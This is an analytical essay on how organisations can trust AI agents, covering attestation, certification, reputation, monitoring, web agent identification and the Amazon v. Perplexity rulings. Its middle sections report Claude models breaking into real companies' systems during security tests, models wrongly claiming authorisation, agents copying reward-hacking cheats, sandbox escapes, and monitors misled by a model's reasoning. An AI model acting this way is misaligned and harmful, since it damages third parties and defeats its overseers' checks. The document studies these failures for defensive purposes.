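Restricting the form of an answer does not show that its source has the authority to give it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a system that asks whether a draft has approval for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". The answer leaves no room for a planted instruction, but a false "yes" could send the whole draft outside the company, so the system also has to confirm that the answer comes from someone authorized to approve the release.

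Alice can also authorize a source of instructions in advance, for example by telling the assistant to carry out the tasks on her manager's list. She should still limit the kinds of action the assistant can take based on the list, because somebody else may be able to edit it.

These distinctions are easy to lose when one agent summarizes its work for another. The summary "The figures are correct and the report can go to Dana" might combine a fact from a record with an approval from Alice, or both parts might come from the record. Zhou and Zhang suggest linking each statement in a summary to its original source and recording which decisions that source may influence. A system called multi-CaMeL sends trusted instructions and tool data between agents through separate channels. The reviewing agent's planner would then receive Alice's instructions without the text of record 14.

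## Whether the AI itself can be trusted

Tracking where each instruction came from can stop a stranger's text from steering Alice's assistant, but an agent can also do harm with no stranger involved. When her company calls the assistant a "trusted agent", it could be making any of four claims:

| Claim | Typical evidence | Why the evidence does not settle how the agent will behave |
|---|---|---|
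| This is the named agent | A certificate and its private key | The real assistant can misread Alice's request |
| It runs the stated model | A signed measurement of the software and weights | The approved model can have a flaw that its testers missed |
| It has authority | A grant or token | The assistant can misuse a permission it really holds |
| It will behave acceptably | Tests, a track record, monitoring | The next situation may differ from all the earlier ones |

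The claims are largely independent. As *Who Governs the Machine?* points out, an agent can present a valid workload identity while running a compromised model. Even the first three claims together do not imply good behavior. The assistant could have a genuine certificate, the approved model and a narrow grant to mail one report to Dana, and still fill the report with invented figures. A relying party can check identity, model and authority when a request arrives, but it can only predict whether the agent will behave well.

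### Break-ins during security tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during tests. Anthropic knew which models it was testing, and no outside attacker was directing them.

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, gave them access. The prompts did not specify which systems the exercise covered. Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards that its released models use to block cyberattacks, as is standard in such tests.

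- Claude Mythos 5 decided to reach its target through a malicious software package. It registered a disposable email address and uploaded the package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.
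- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the flag at the fictional company, so it attacked a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It searched nearby network addresses and broke into an unrelated system, but stopped when it recognized a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It then took control of a third party's machine.

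Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) covered the first three cases and treated them mostly as operational failures. The models kept writing that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic accepted those statements at face value. By September, it had concluded that two kinds of misalignment were involved. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

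The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the results of the model's tool calls, one at a time, to separate copies of it, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized only about 1% as such in its written reasoning. Anthropic then reran parts of the incident with stronger clues that the internet was real. The model acknowledged this possibility more often but attacked about as often as before. Stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

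Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but made a different mistake, assuming that it had permission. When researchers asked whether it was authorized, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had authorized it and whether the authorization covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it had no authorization.

Anthropic found no sign that any model had tried to conceal its actions, work with other agents or pursue a goal beyond the exercise. It considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it also revised its account to be less favorable to itself, and it has given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access to investigate.

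### Proving which model is running

Anthropic knew which model it was testing because it ran the models itself. Alice's company sends its requests to a provider, which could secretly substitute a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found no software method that reliably catches a provider determined to hide a substitution. An auditor can detect even small changes to a model from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, but only if the provider releases those probabilities and the auditor has a reference copy of the model.

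Hardware attestation gives stronger evidence. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a computer that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the basic procedure, which for a language model would work roughly as follows:

1. **Measurement.** The hardware computes a hash of the software as it loads. That software then computes a hash of the model's weights. Together these form the measurement, m.
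2. **Signature.** The relying party sends a random number, n, which it has never used before. The hardware signs m and n with a key that only it holds. A chain of certificates connects that key to the manufacturer.
3. **Check.** The relying party confirms that the signature leads back to the manufacturer, that m equals a reference value it already trusts, and that n is the number it just sent. The random number prevents a provider from reusing an old report.

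Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so the relying party needs evidence about those too. On the current NVIDIA hardware tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the relying party receives one report on the main processor's software and another on the graphics processor. The overhead of this method is no longer very large. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) measured less than 11% for common operations on a slightly older combination of Intel and NVIDIA hardware.

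A matching measurement shows that the provider loaded the approved files. A flawed model also matches its own hash, so someone still has to decide which files to approve. The relying party also has to trust the manufacturer. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, and *πCreds* (2026) warns that attackers with physical access can extract the signing keys, which makes the reports worthless.

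The measurement may also omit much of the agent. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a developer to prove that a particular open-source safety filter checked an agent's answer. The signed report contains a hash of the filter's code and a hash of the question and answer together. In simulated attacks, verification caught every change to the code, the report or the answer. But the developer's agent stays private and unmeasured, and in the experiments its model ran on an outside service. The content filter caught only 54% of unsafe examples. A dishonest developer could study the public filter and find ways around it, so Jin and colleagues warn against treating or advertising the proof as evidence of safety.

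A fuller check would include the agent's configuration. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design in which the agent starts only if its model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt match the approved versions. The prototype makes these comparisons inside one program, without signed hardware reports, and does not check any further agents that the request reaches. Even a complete version would run before the assistant opened record 14, so it would not catch anything someone had planted there.

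Attestation would have proved that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded the package to PyPI, but would not have given anyone a reason to expect the upload.

### Test results and certificates

Attestation is more useful when it connects a running model to tests of that model. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) load a model and a set of tests into a trusted execution environment. The environment runs the tests and signs a record containing the test result and a hash of the weights. When a user later sends a question, the environment confirms that the model has the same hash and signs a statement linking the model, its test result, the question and the reply. Neither the developer nor the auditor has to show the other its files.

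Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small Llama model on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), compared with $0.12 on a graphics processor without these protections. They expect protected graphics processors to remove most of the difference, and the overhead that Chantasantitam and colleagues measured supports this.

This solves the problem of a provider that tests one model and sells another. But the signed result describes the model under the auditor's test conditions, and an agent also has a system prompt, tools and a task. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) therefore proposes a certificate for the whole configuration: the model version, system prompt, tools and safety controls. If any of these changed, the agent would have to be identified again and perhaps recertified. Authorization servers would check the certificate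 before issuing tokens for sensitive work. The Box Commons is a trade association being formed to set such standards, so it would benefit if NIST adopted the idea.

Recertifying an agent after a change is sensible, but Anthropic's reruns show how much behavior can vary while the model and its tools stay the same. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of cases when the last message it had read was a reminder of the exercise's scope, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified reruns. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a more forceful note from the operator reduced it to zero. A certificate that lists every component of an agent could therefore still leave out the messages that change its behavior.

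Testers could try to cover more situations. Anthropic tests its models extensively before release, but it had never tried a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its scope. It has since added such a test, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the test cannot show how they would act on a real network.

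Two models with similar test results can also differ in important ways. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure when it reached a legitimate obstacle. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because employees found it much more usable. The company now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

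A single good result is also weak evidence that a model can be trusted. The research model stopped its attack after recognizing a real company, but when Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases.

Tests remain useful for comparing models under stated conditions. In one set of simulated tasks, Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. A certificate that gives such rates, with the conditions and the number of runs, would be much more informative than one that only declares an agent safe.

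### When agents learn from each other's work

Most behavioral tests examine one agent at a time, but Alice's assistant shares its work with a reviewing agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on what happens when agents can see one another's work.

Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code that treated particular test inputs as special cases. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail the test, or report that the test was wrong. It cheated if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass.

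In the team experiments, agents could open a file containing their teammates' earlier submissions. An automatic check usually labeled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. The main results for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, were:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted work | 33% |
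| After seeing only honest work | 4% |
| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged the cheat, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Most of the difference between the first two rows comes from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents in teams after Vaid removed it from their instructions.

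An accepted cheat could influence other agents by signaling that cheating is allowed or by showing them how to do it. Both effects seem to matter. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%, so most still copied a cheat they had just learned was against the rules.

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it went on to cheat. A company that relies on one agent to check another should consider hiding rejected work from other agents, although Vaid has not yet tested whether this helps. Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the check had already accepted it.

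Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent could see the code of six neighbors, without labels. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These rates should not be applied to agents in general. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents used the same model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

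The experiments show that a model's cheating rate can go from 7% to 94% with the same weights and the same rule against cheating. A certificate based on how the model behaves when working alone would have been badly misleading. Authenticating the teammates would not have helped either, because the cheating code did come from them.

### Track records

Alice's company can test its own agents, but it may know nothing about an outside agent that offers to draw charts. The company's assistant could look up how earlier customers rated that agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) distinguishes an agent's *reputation*, its public history, from *trust*, the standard a particular customer sets for a given task. The two can differ widely because an agent can earn an excellent reputation by accepting only easy work.

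A reputation encourages good behavior if losing it is expensive. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can either keep working honestly or cheat its customers once and start again. In simplified form, cheating pays when

G > V + K + S

where G is what the agent can take at once, V is the future income it loses along with its reputation, K is the cost of starting again, and S is any deposit it forfeits. If a new name costs almost nothing, K is close to zero. If the new name can also attract customers quickly, V is small. A better reputation does not always solve the problem, because it raises V but also leads customers to entrust the agent with more, which raises G. A large deposit discourages cheating, but it makes honest work more expensive as well.

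The model describes someone who weighs future income. This fits the agent's operator better than the agent, which may not care about its ratings at all. Mythos 5 broke into a database, but not because it had calculated that a good reputation was worth less than what it would gain.

Copying also makes an agent's reputation less reliable. A surgeon's record describes one surgeon, but an operator can make a thousand copies of a well-rated agent, give some of them different instructions, and run them all under the same name. According to *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), classical reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and do not directly deal with replaced code. An operator can also run an exact copy of a badly rated agent under a new name, without its bad ratings. Copies can also rate each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example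 of what computer scientists call a *Sybil attack*, in which an agent registers many identities to create a false history of satisfied customers.

Xiong, Li and colleagues examined ERC-8004, a system of public registries where anyone can register an agent or rate one, in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). The registries run on three blockchains (shared public ledgers), and by May 2026 they already contained more than 170,000 agents.

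| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a valid registration file and a working address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged for coordinated fake activity | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid ratings once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

An owner can also transfer an agent's entry to someone else. The ratings stay with the entry, so a buyer could acquire a good history they didn't earn.

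*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tying every agent to a verified person or organization, so that others can see which agents belong together. This makes a bad record much harder to escape, but a verified identity is still mostly evidence about the operator rather than the AI. Anthropic, for example, is well known and easy to hold to account, but its models still broke into other companies' systems.

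### Watching an agent while it works

A monitor checks what an agent is doing now, so it does not depend on earlier tests or ratings. It can use the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results, and sometimes the model's written reasoning. A *blocking* monitor checks each action before it happens, while an *offline* monitor checks the record afterward.

Anthropic tried both kinds of monitor on its records of the three incidents it studied most closely. For the blocking monitor, it used the one that checks tool calls in Claude Code, its programming agent, when the agent works without asking for approval.

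| Incident | Blocking monitor | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Would have denied 66% of actions | Flagged about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | Would have denied 55% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Research model | Would have denied 7% of actions | Flagged the incident, probably only because the model had noted the harm |

The offline monitor did badly on Mythos 5 because it relied on the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet was simulated, and the monitor, itself a Claude model, treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. But without the reasoning, the monitor would probably have missed the research model's break-in, because the actions alone looked much like an ordinary exercise.

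Anthropic reports that its newer blocking monitors, designed to detect escapes from a sandbox, reliably catch all of this behavior. This is encouraging, but the test covered the kind of failure the monitors were built to catch. Broader monitors produce more false alarms. The classifiers that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released models would have stopped all three incidents, but they block legitimate security work so often that Anthropic leaves them off in these tests.

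The Box Commons argues that monitoring is too late for agents, because by the time a system flags an action, the agent has already taken it. This is a good objection to offline monitoring. PyPI removed the malicious package in less than an hour, but 15 machines had already installed it. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed it. A blocking monitor avoids the delay, but it has to allow or block an action before the consequences are visible. It might stop an agent from deleting an account, but it could easily allow a harmless-looking download that turns out to contain another company's customer records.

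### Relying on limits instead of confidence

*Zero trust* is an approach to security in which no request gets access just because it comes from inside the organization or from a familiar party. Applied to agents, it suggests that a company should assume an agent may misbehave and limit what the agent can reach, rather than try to establish that it will behave well.

This is a strong reply to most of the problems above. The record server can withhold record 41 without using any information about the assistant's model, test results or reputation, and this works equally well whether the request results from a planted instruction, a misunderstanding or a reckless plan. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

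However, they were not isolated, and nobody noticed for months. Once the outer limit had failed, the only remaining protection was the model's restraint. Some tasks also require access that a strict limit would remove. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the internet, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions there.

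Limits also work only if credentials stay with the right party. The security company's database presumably had access controls, but Mythos 5 got past them with credentials that the company's scanner had leaked. Requiring proof of possession could have prevented that.

Harm that stays within the limits is a harder problem. Vaid's agents cheated by writing a file and submitting it, which were the actions their task required. A rule about tools or recipients cannot distinguish an honest solution from one that special-cases a test, so someone has to examine the work.

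Finally, a company can't choose sensible limits without some estimate of how the agent will behave. If p is the chance that the assistant misuses a permission and h is the most harm it could then do, the expected harm is at most

p × h

Limits reduce h, while tests and monitoring help to estimate p. A rough estimate is enough for the company when h is small. But if an agent can move money or publish software, h is large and even a low p may be too high, and current tests cannot reliably show that p is low. Running many agents adds to the risk, because agents with the same model can share a flaw and, as in Vaid's networks, pick up bad behavior from one another.

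The Box Commons would extend zero trust to behavior by requiring a current safety certificate before an agent receives sensitive access. A company could reasonably consider a certificate when deciding whether to relax a limit, but should not use it in place of one. Ordinary test results are probably enough to justify letting Alice's assistant read the 40 approved records, provided it has no way to send them anywhere. They don't justify sending the report without her approval.

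## Recognizing agents from outside the organization

Alice's company can limit her assistant because it issued the assistant's credentials and runs the systems the assistant uses. An online shop lacks this control over the agents that visit it. Suppose Alice, at home, asks a shopping agent to buy a printer. The shop did not issue the agent's identity, may never have heard of the company that made the agent, and cannot inspect the machine it runs on.

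If the agent works in a browser where Alice is already logged in, its requests look like hers. When she logs in, the shop gives the browser a string called a *cookie*, which the browser sends back with every later request, whether Alice or the agent makes it. The blog Educated Guesswork points out that people can therefore use such an agent on a site even if the site's operator objects.

An employer could give an agent its own account and require staff to use it, but a shop can only ask its customers to use such an account. NIST's planned project will not help much at first because it excludes agents from outside the organization.

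### Signing each request

Browsers and bots identify themselves to websites with a *user-agent string*, a line of text that might give the name and version of Chrome. Any program can send any string, so an agent can pose as Chrome and a fraudster's bot can pose as a well-known agent. Some companies publish the network addresses their bots use, but addresses change, and customers of the same cloud provider may share an address.

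*Web Bot Auth* replaces the unsupported claim with a signature. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a method for signing chosen parts of a web request. If Alice's shopping agent runs in its operator's data center, the process works like this:

1. **Publishing a key.** The operator creates a pair of keys and puts the public one in a file at a standard address on its own website, here agents.example.
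2. **Signing the request.** Before the agent requests a page, its software signs the shop's host name and the location of the key file, along with the time and an expiry time.
3. **Sending the signature.** The agent attaches the signature, a list of the parts it covers, and the location of the key file.
4. **Finding the key.** The shop fetches the key file, or uses a copy it saved earlier. A company that filters the shop's traffic can do this for it.
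5. **Verifying.** The shop reassembles the signed parts from the request it received and checks them against the signature and the public key. It also checks that the signature has not expired.
6. **Deciding.** The shop applies its own rules about what this operator's agents may do.

The extra lines in the request might look like this, with the long strings shortened:

```
Signature-Agent: "https://agents.example"
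Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=1796464800;expires=1796464860;
    keyid="poqk...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0...:
```

The "@authority" entry is the shop's host name. It stops another site from reusing the signature, as the server address does in a DPoP proof. But the signature in this example does not cover the rest of the page's address, so someone who obtained it could use it for other pages at the same shop during the minute before it expires. The operator can prevent this by signing the full address and adding a number that the shop accepts only once.

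HTTP Message Signatures has been a published IETF standard since 2024. Web Bot Auth is not yet a standard, but companies already use it. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote the initial drafts, and the IETF set up a working group for it in 2025. That year, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, began checking the signatures, and OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests. Amazon's cloud business also offers Web Bot Auth to customers who run browser agents on its machines.

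A valid signature lets the shop identify the operator, but not confirm that the agent is acting for Alice, that she asked for anything, or whether the agent is there to buy one printer or copy the whole catalog. Anyone can register a website and publish a key, so a signature from an unknown operator establishes little more than that later requests signed with the same key come from the same source. Reyzelman (2026) makes a similar point in *Intent, Not Identity*, arguing that the identity systems now being built can establish who is making a request but not whether to allow it.

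The method suits agents in a data center better than agents on people's own computers. If an operator put its private key inside a browser that millions of people download, someone would extract it. The browser could instead ask the operator to sign each request, but then the operator would learn which sites each user visits. Giving every copy of the browser its own key would avoid that, but a site could use the key to recognize the same person on every visit.

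### Proving what the customer approved

Before charging Alice's card, the shop wants evidence that she intends to buy the printer. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), introduced in September 2025, provides this through *mandates*, signed records of what a customer has approved.

If Alice is present, the shop signs an offer listing the printer, the price and the delivery terms, and she signs her acceptance on her own device. Neither side can later change the price without invalidating a signature. If she will be away, she signs instructions beforehand, for example to buy a laser printer for at most $200 by Friday, and the agent can complete a purchase that fits them. The payment companies receive a further mandate showing that an agent was involved.

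A mandate for an exact purchase protects strongly against a changed item or price. Advance instructions leave more decisions to the agent, which could still choose a poor printer for $199. Mandates also don't help a site that is only deciding whether to let an agent browse.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced a month after AP2, covers part of that earlier stage. It builds on Web Bot Auth, and a signed request also indicates whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay. The request can include payment details and information that helps the shop recognize a returning customer. The agent declares its own purpose, however, and one that signs a request to browse may still copy the catalog.

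The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at ways to issue *authenticators* to agents, according to NIST. These would let an agent prove its identity while remaining bound to a particular user. NIST said in August 2026 that this work was in its early phases. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists FIDO among several organizations that are also trying to add a layer of human approval.

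KYA-OS (Know Your Agent Operating System) is meant for more than shopping. In March 2026, the identity company Vouched donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry standards group, which renamed it the following month. The foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes two building blocks. A *decentralized identifier* is a name that its owner can prove they control with a cryptographic key, without a central registry. A *verifiable credential* is a signed statement that other parties can check, such as "Alice lets this agent spend up to $200 on a printer".

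The framework has three levels. Organizations at the lowest level keep the identifiers they already use. The middle level requires decentralized identifiers, delegation through credentials, and a way to revoke them. The highest level adds management of an agent's identity throughout its lifetime and logs that nobody can alter.

The foundation emphasizes that organizations can verify one another's agents without prior coordination. A shop can check a credential's signature this way, but it still needs a reason to trust whoever issued the credential. In early demonstrations, agents bought goods while the seller verified the agent, its permissions and the human buyer. In its announcement, the foundation does not report how many shops or agents use KYA-OS.

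| Scheme | What the shop can check | What it still has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which operator's key signed the request | The user's wishes and the agent's purpose |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Which agent signed, and whether it declared that it was browsing or paying | Whether the declaration is true |
| AP2 | What purchase, or limits on a purchase, the customer signed | Whether the agent chose well within those limits |
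| FIDO's agent authenticators | In the future, that an agent is bound to a particular user | Depends on a design still in progress |
| KYA-OS | The agent, the person behind it and the permissions delegated to it | The issuers of the credentials |

The shop could combine these methods, using Web Bot Auth while the agent browses and AP2 when it pays. But all of them need the agent to cooperate, and an agent that can get what it needs by looking like a customer has little reason to do so if the shop might then turn it away.

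### Amazon v. Perplexity

That conflict is now in court. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet that runs on the user's computer. Comet includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop for the user. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page.

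Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not want Perplexity's AI products in its store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" and identify its agents, as the store's conditions of use require. Amazon sued in November.

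According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string showing that a customer had activated the Assistant. The MIT AI Agent Index found no published technical method for Comet to identify itself, and cites outside accounts that it sends the same user-agent string as Chrome.

Amazon argues that a business that makes purchases for customers should operate openly and respect a store's decision not to take part. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*, it compares Comet to food delivery apps, which work openly with restaurants, and to travel agencies that book airline tickets. Amazon also warns that agents can cause "rogue actions and unintended consequences", and argues that website owners are best placed to guard against them, according to MLex's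 *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

Perplexity sees its Assistant as part of the user. In a November 2025 blog post reposted by Sneos (2025), it wrote that an AI assistant "must be indistinguishable from you". According to the post, the Assistant visits sites with the user's credentials, permissions and rights, and cannot do anything the user can't. Perplexity argues that companies have no right to discriminate against people because of the AI they choose. In court, it compared the Assistant to Safari, which can fill in a customer's address and payment details. It also called Amazon's legal threat "a bully tactic" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

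Neither comparison fits well. Unlike a delivery app, which has its own dealings with restaurants, Comet operates the customer's existing account. Safari fills in a form that the customer has opened, while the Assistant may choose the product. Perplexity is right that the Assistant has no more permissions than its user, but the Assistant may use them in ways the user didn't intend, for example by following an instruction planted in a product review. A shop that knew an agent was placing the order could ask the customer to confirm it.

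Amazon's position also has a weakness. According to SCC Online, Amazon said the user-agent string would let it block the Assistant. Perplexity could therefore meet the demand for honesty only by giving Amazon a way to block the Assistant.

### The rulings

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. To win under the federal law, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

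| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | District court in California | Barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems while the case continued |
| March | District court | Refused to suspend that order during an appeal, but allowed seven days to ask a higher court |
| By March 17 | Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals | Suspended the order during the appeal |
| August 4 | Ninth Circuit | Canceled the order and sent the case back |
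| September 10 | Ninth Circuit | Rejected Amazon's request to reconsider |

Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in the March order, Judge Maxine Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit had held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. On this view, a customer's permission could not replace Amazon's. The order also required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected. The ban never took full effect. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports a seven-day pause, and Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports the longer suspension that followed.

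In August, three judges unanimously concluded that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claims. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the Ninth Circuit as the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to agents. Its reasoning had three main steps:

1. To access a computer means to enter it, and the law punishes "whoever" does so without authorization, which refers to a person.
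2. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot be the one who accesses Amazon.
3. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send instructions, but only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The person who accesses Amazon is therefore the user.

The last step depends on how Comet works. A brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and others filed in support of Perplexity describes three parts: an ordinary browser, the Assistant inside it, and Perplexity's servers. Only the browser contacts Amazon, and the user's password stays on the user's device. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, Power's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook directly.

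The judges also applied the *rule of lenity*, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor. If Perplexity was accessing Amazon illegally, its users might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to criminalize using a shopping assistant.

The argument that agents should be security principals does not depend on legal standing, so the ruling does not contradict it. A shop could list Alice's agent separately in its logs while the law treats Alice as the one who entered. The judges in effect followed Saltzer and Schroeder's older practice of attributing a program's actions to the person who runs it.

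The court also did not decide whether an agent has to identify itself. It never reached the question of authorization, and the judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) emphasizes that the outcome could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose operator's servers contact a site directly. Many agents run in their operators' data centers, so this exception could cover many cases.

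Amazon can also still rely on contract law, because the court, in a footnote, left it free to regulate access through its terms of service for users. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) approves of the ruling, but in comments on the same post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what it means for Perplexity's users. He worries that if every site regulated access through its terms, ordinary people could face serious legal trouble for not reading them. He also sees no obvious reason why the law should ignore a preference that Amazon had stated so clearly.

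In September, the Ninth Circuit left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behaved. Any error about those servers could matter, since the August ruling depended on what they do. None of the five rulings is a final judgment.

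The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, a new assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already stated that Muse keeps these details in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. This resembles a broker, but it doesn't identify the agent to Amazon. Amazon evidently recognized at least some of Muse's visits anyway, so an agent that doesn't identify itself can still be detected.

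### What identification can reveal

Amazon and Perplexity both want to speak for the customer, but neither company's argument fully addresses how an identified agent can expose the customer. Flanagan worries most about identifiers that let different services connect one person's activities.

Websites and data brokers have long tracked people across the web, and browser makers and regulators have worked to limit that tracking. A stable agent identifier could undo some of that work. Suppose Alice's agent uses the same identifier to look for affordable housing, compare treatments for a medical condition and ask a pension company whether she can retire. Each service receives one ordinary inquiry. If the services compare records, or sell them to the same broker, someone can link her housing search, medical condition and retirement plans, which she never disclosed together to anyone.

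Agents can make this worse than ordinary tracking, because an agent may carry a statement of what Alice wants, what she will pay and which decisions she has left to it. Flanagan notes that no party to a transaction necessarily needs all of this information, but systems that pass along a user's intentions and trace each delegation create new places where someone could collect it.

The information an agent reveals can also harm its user immediately. If a shop can read Alice's instruction to spend at most $200 on a printer, it has a reason to offer her one for $199. A label that marks every visit as automated may reveal something about the health of a person who uses an agent because of a disability.

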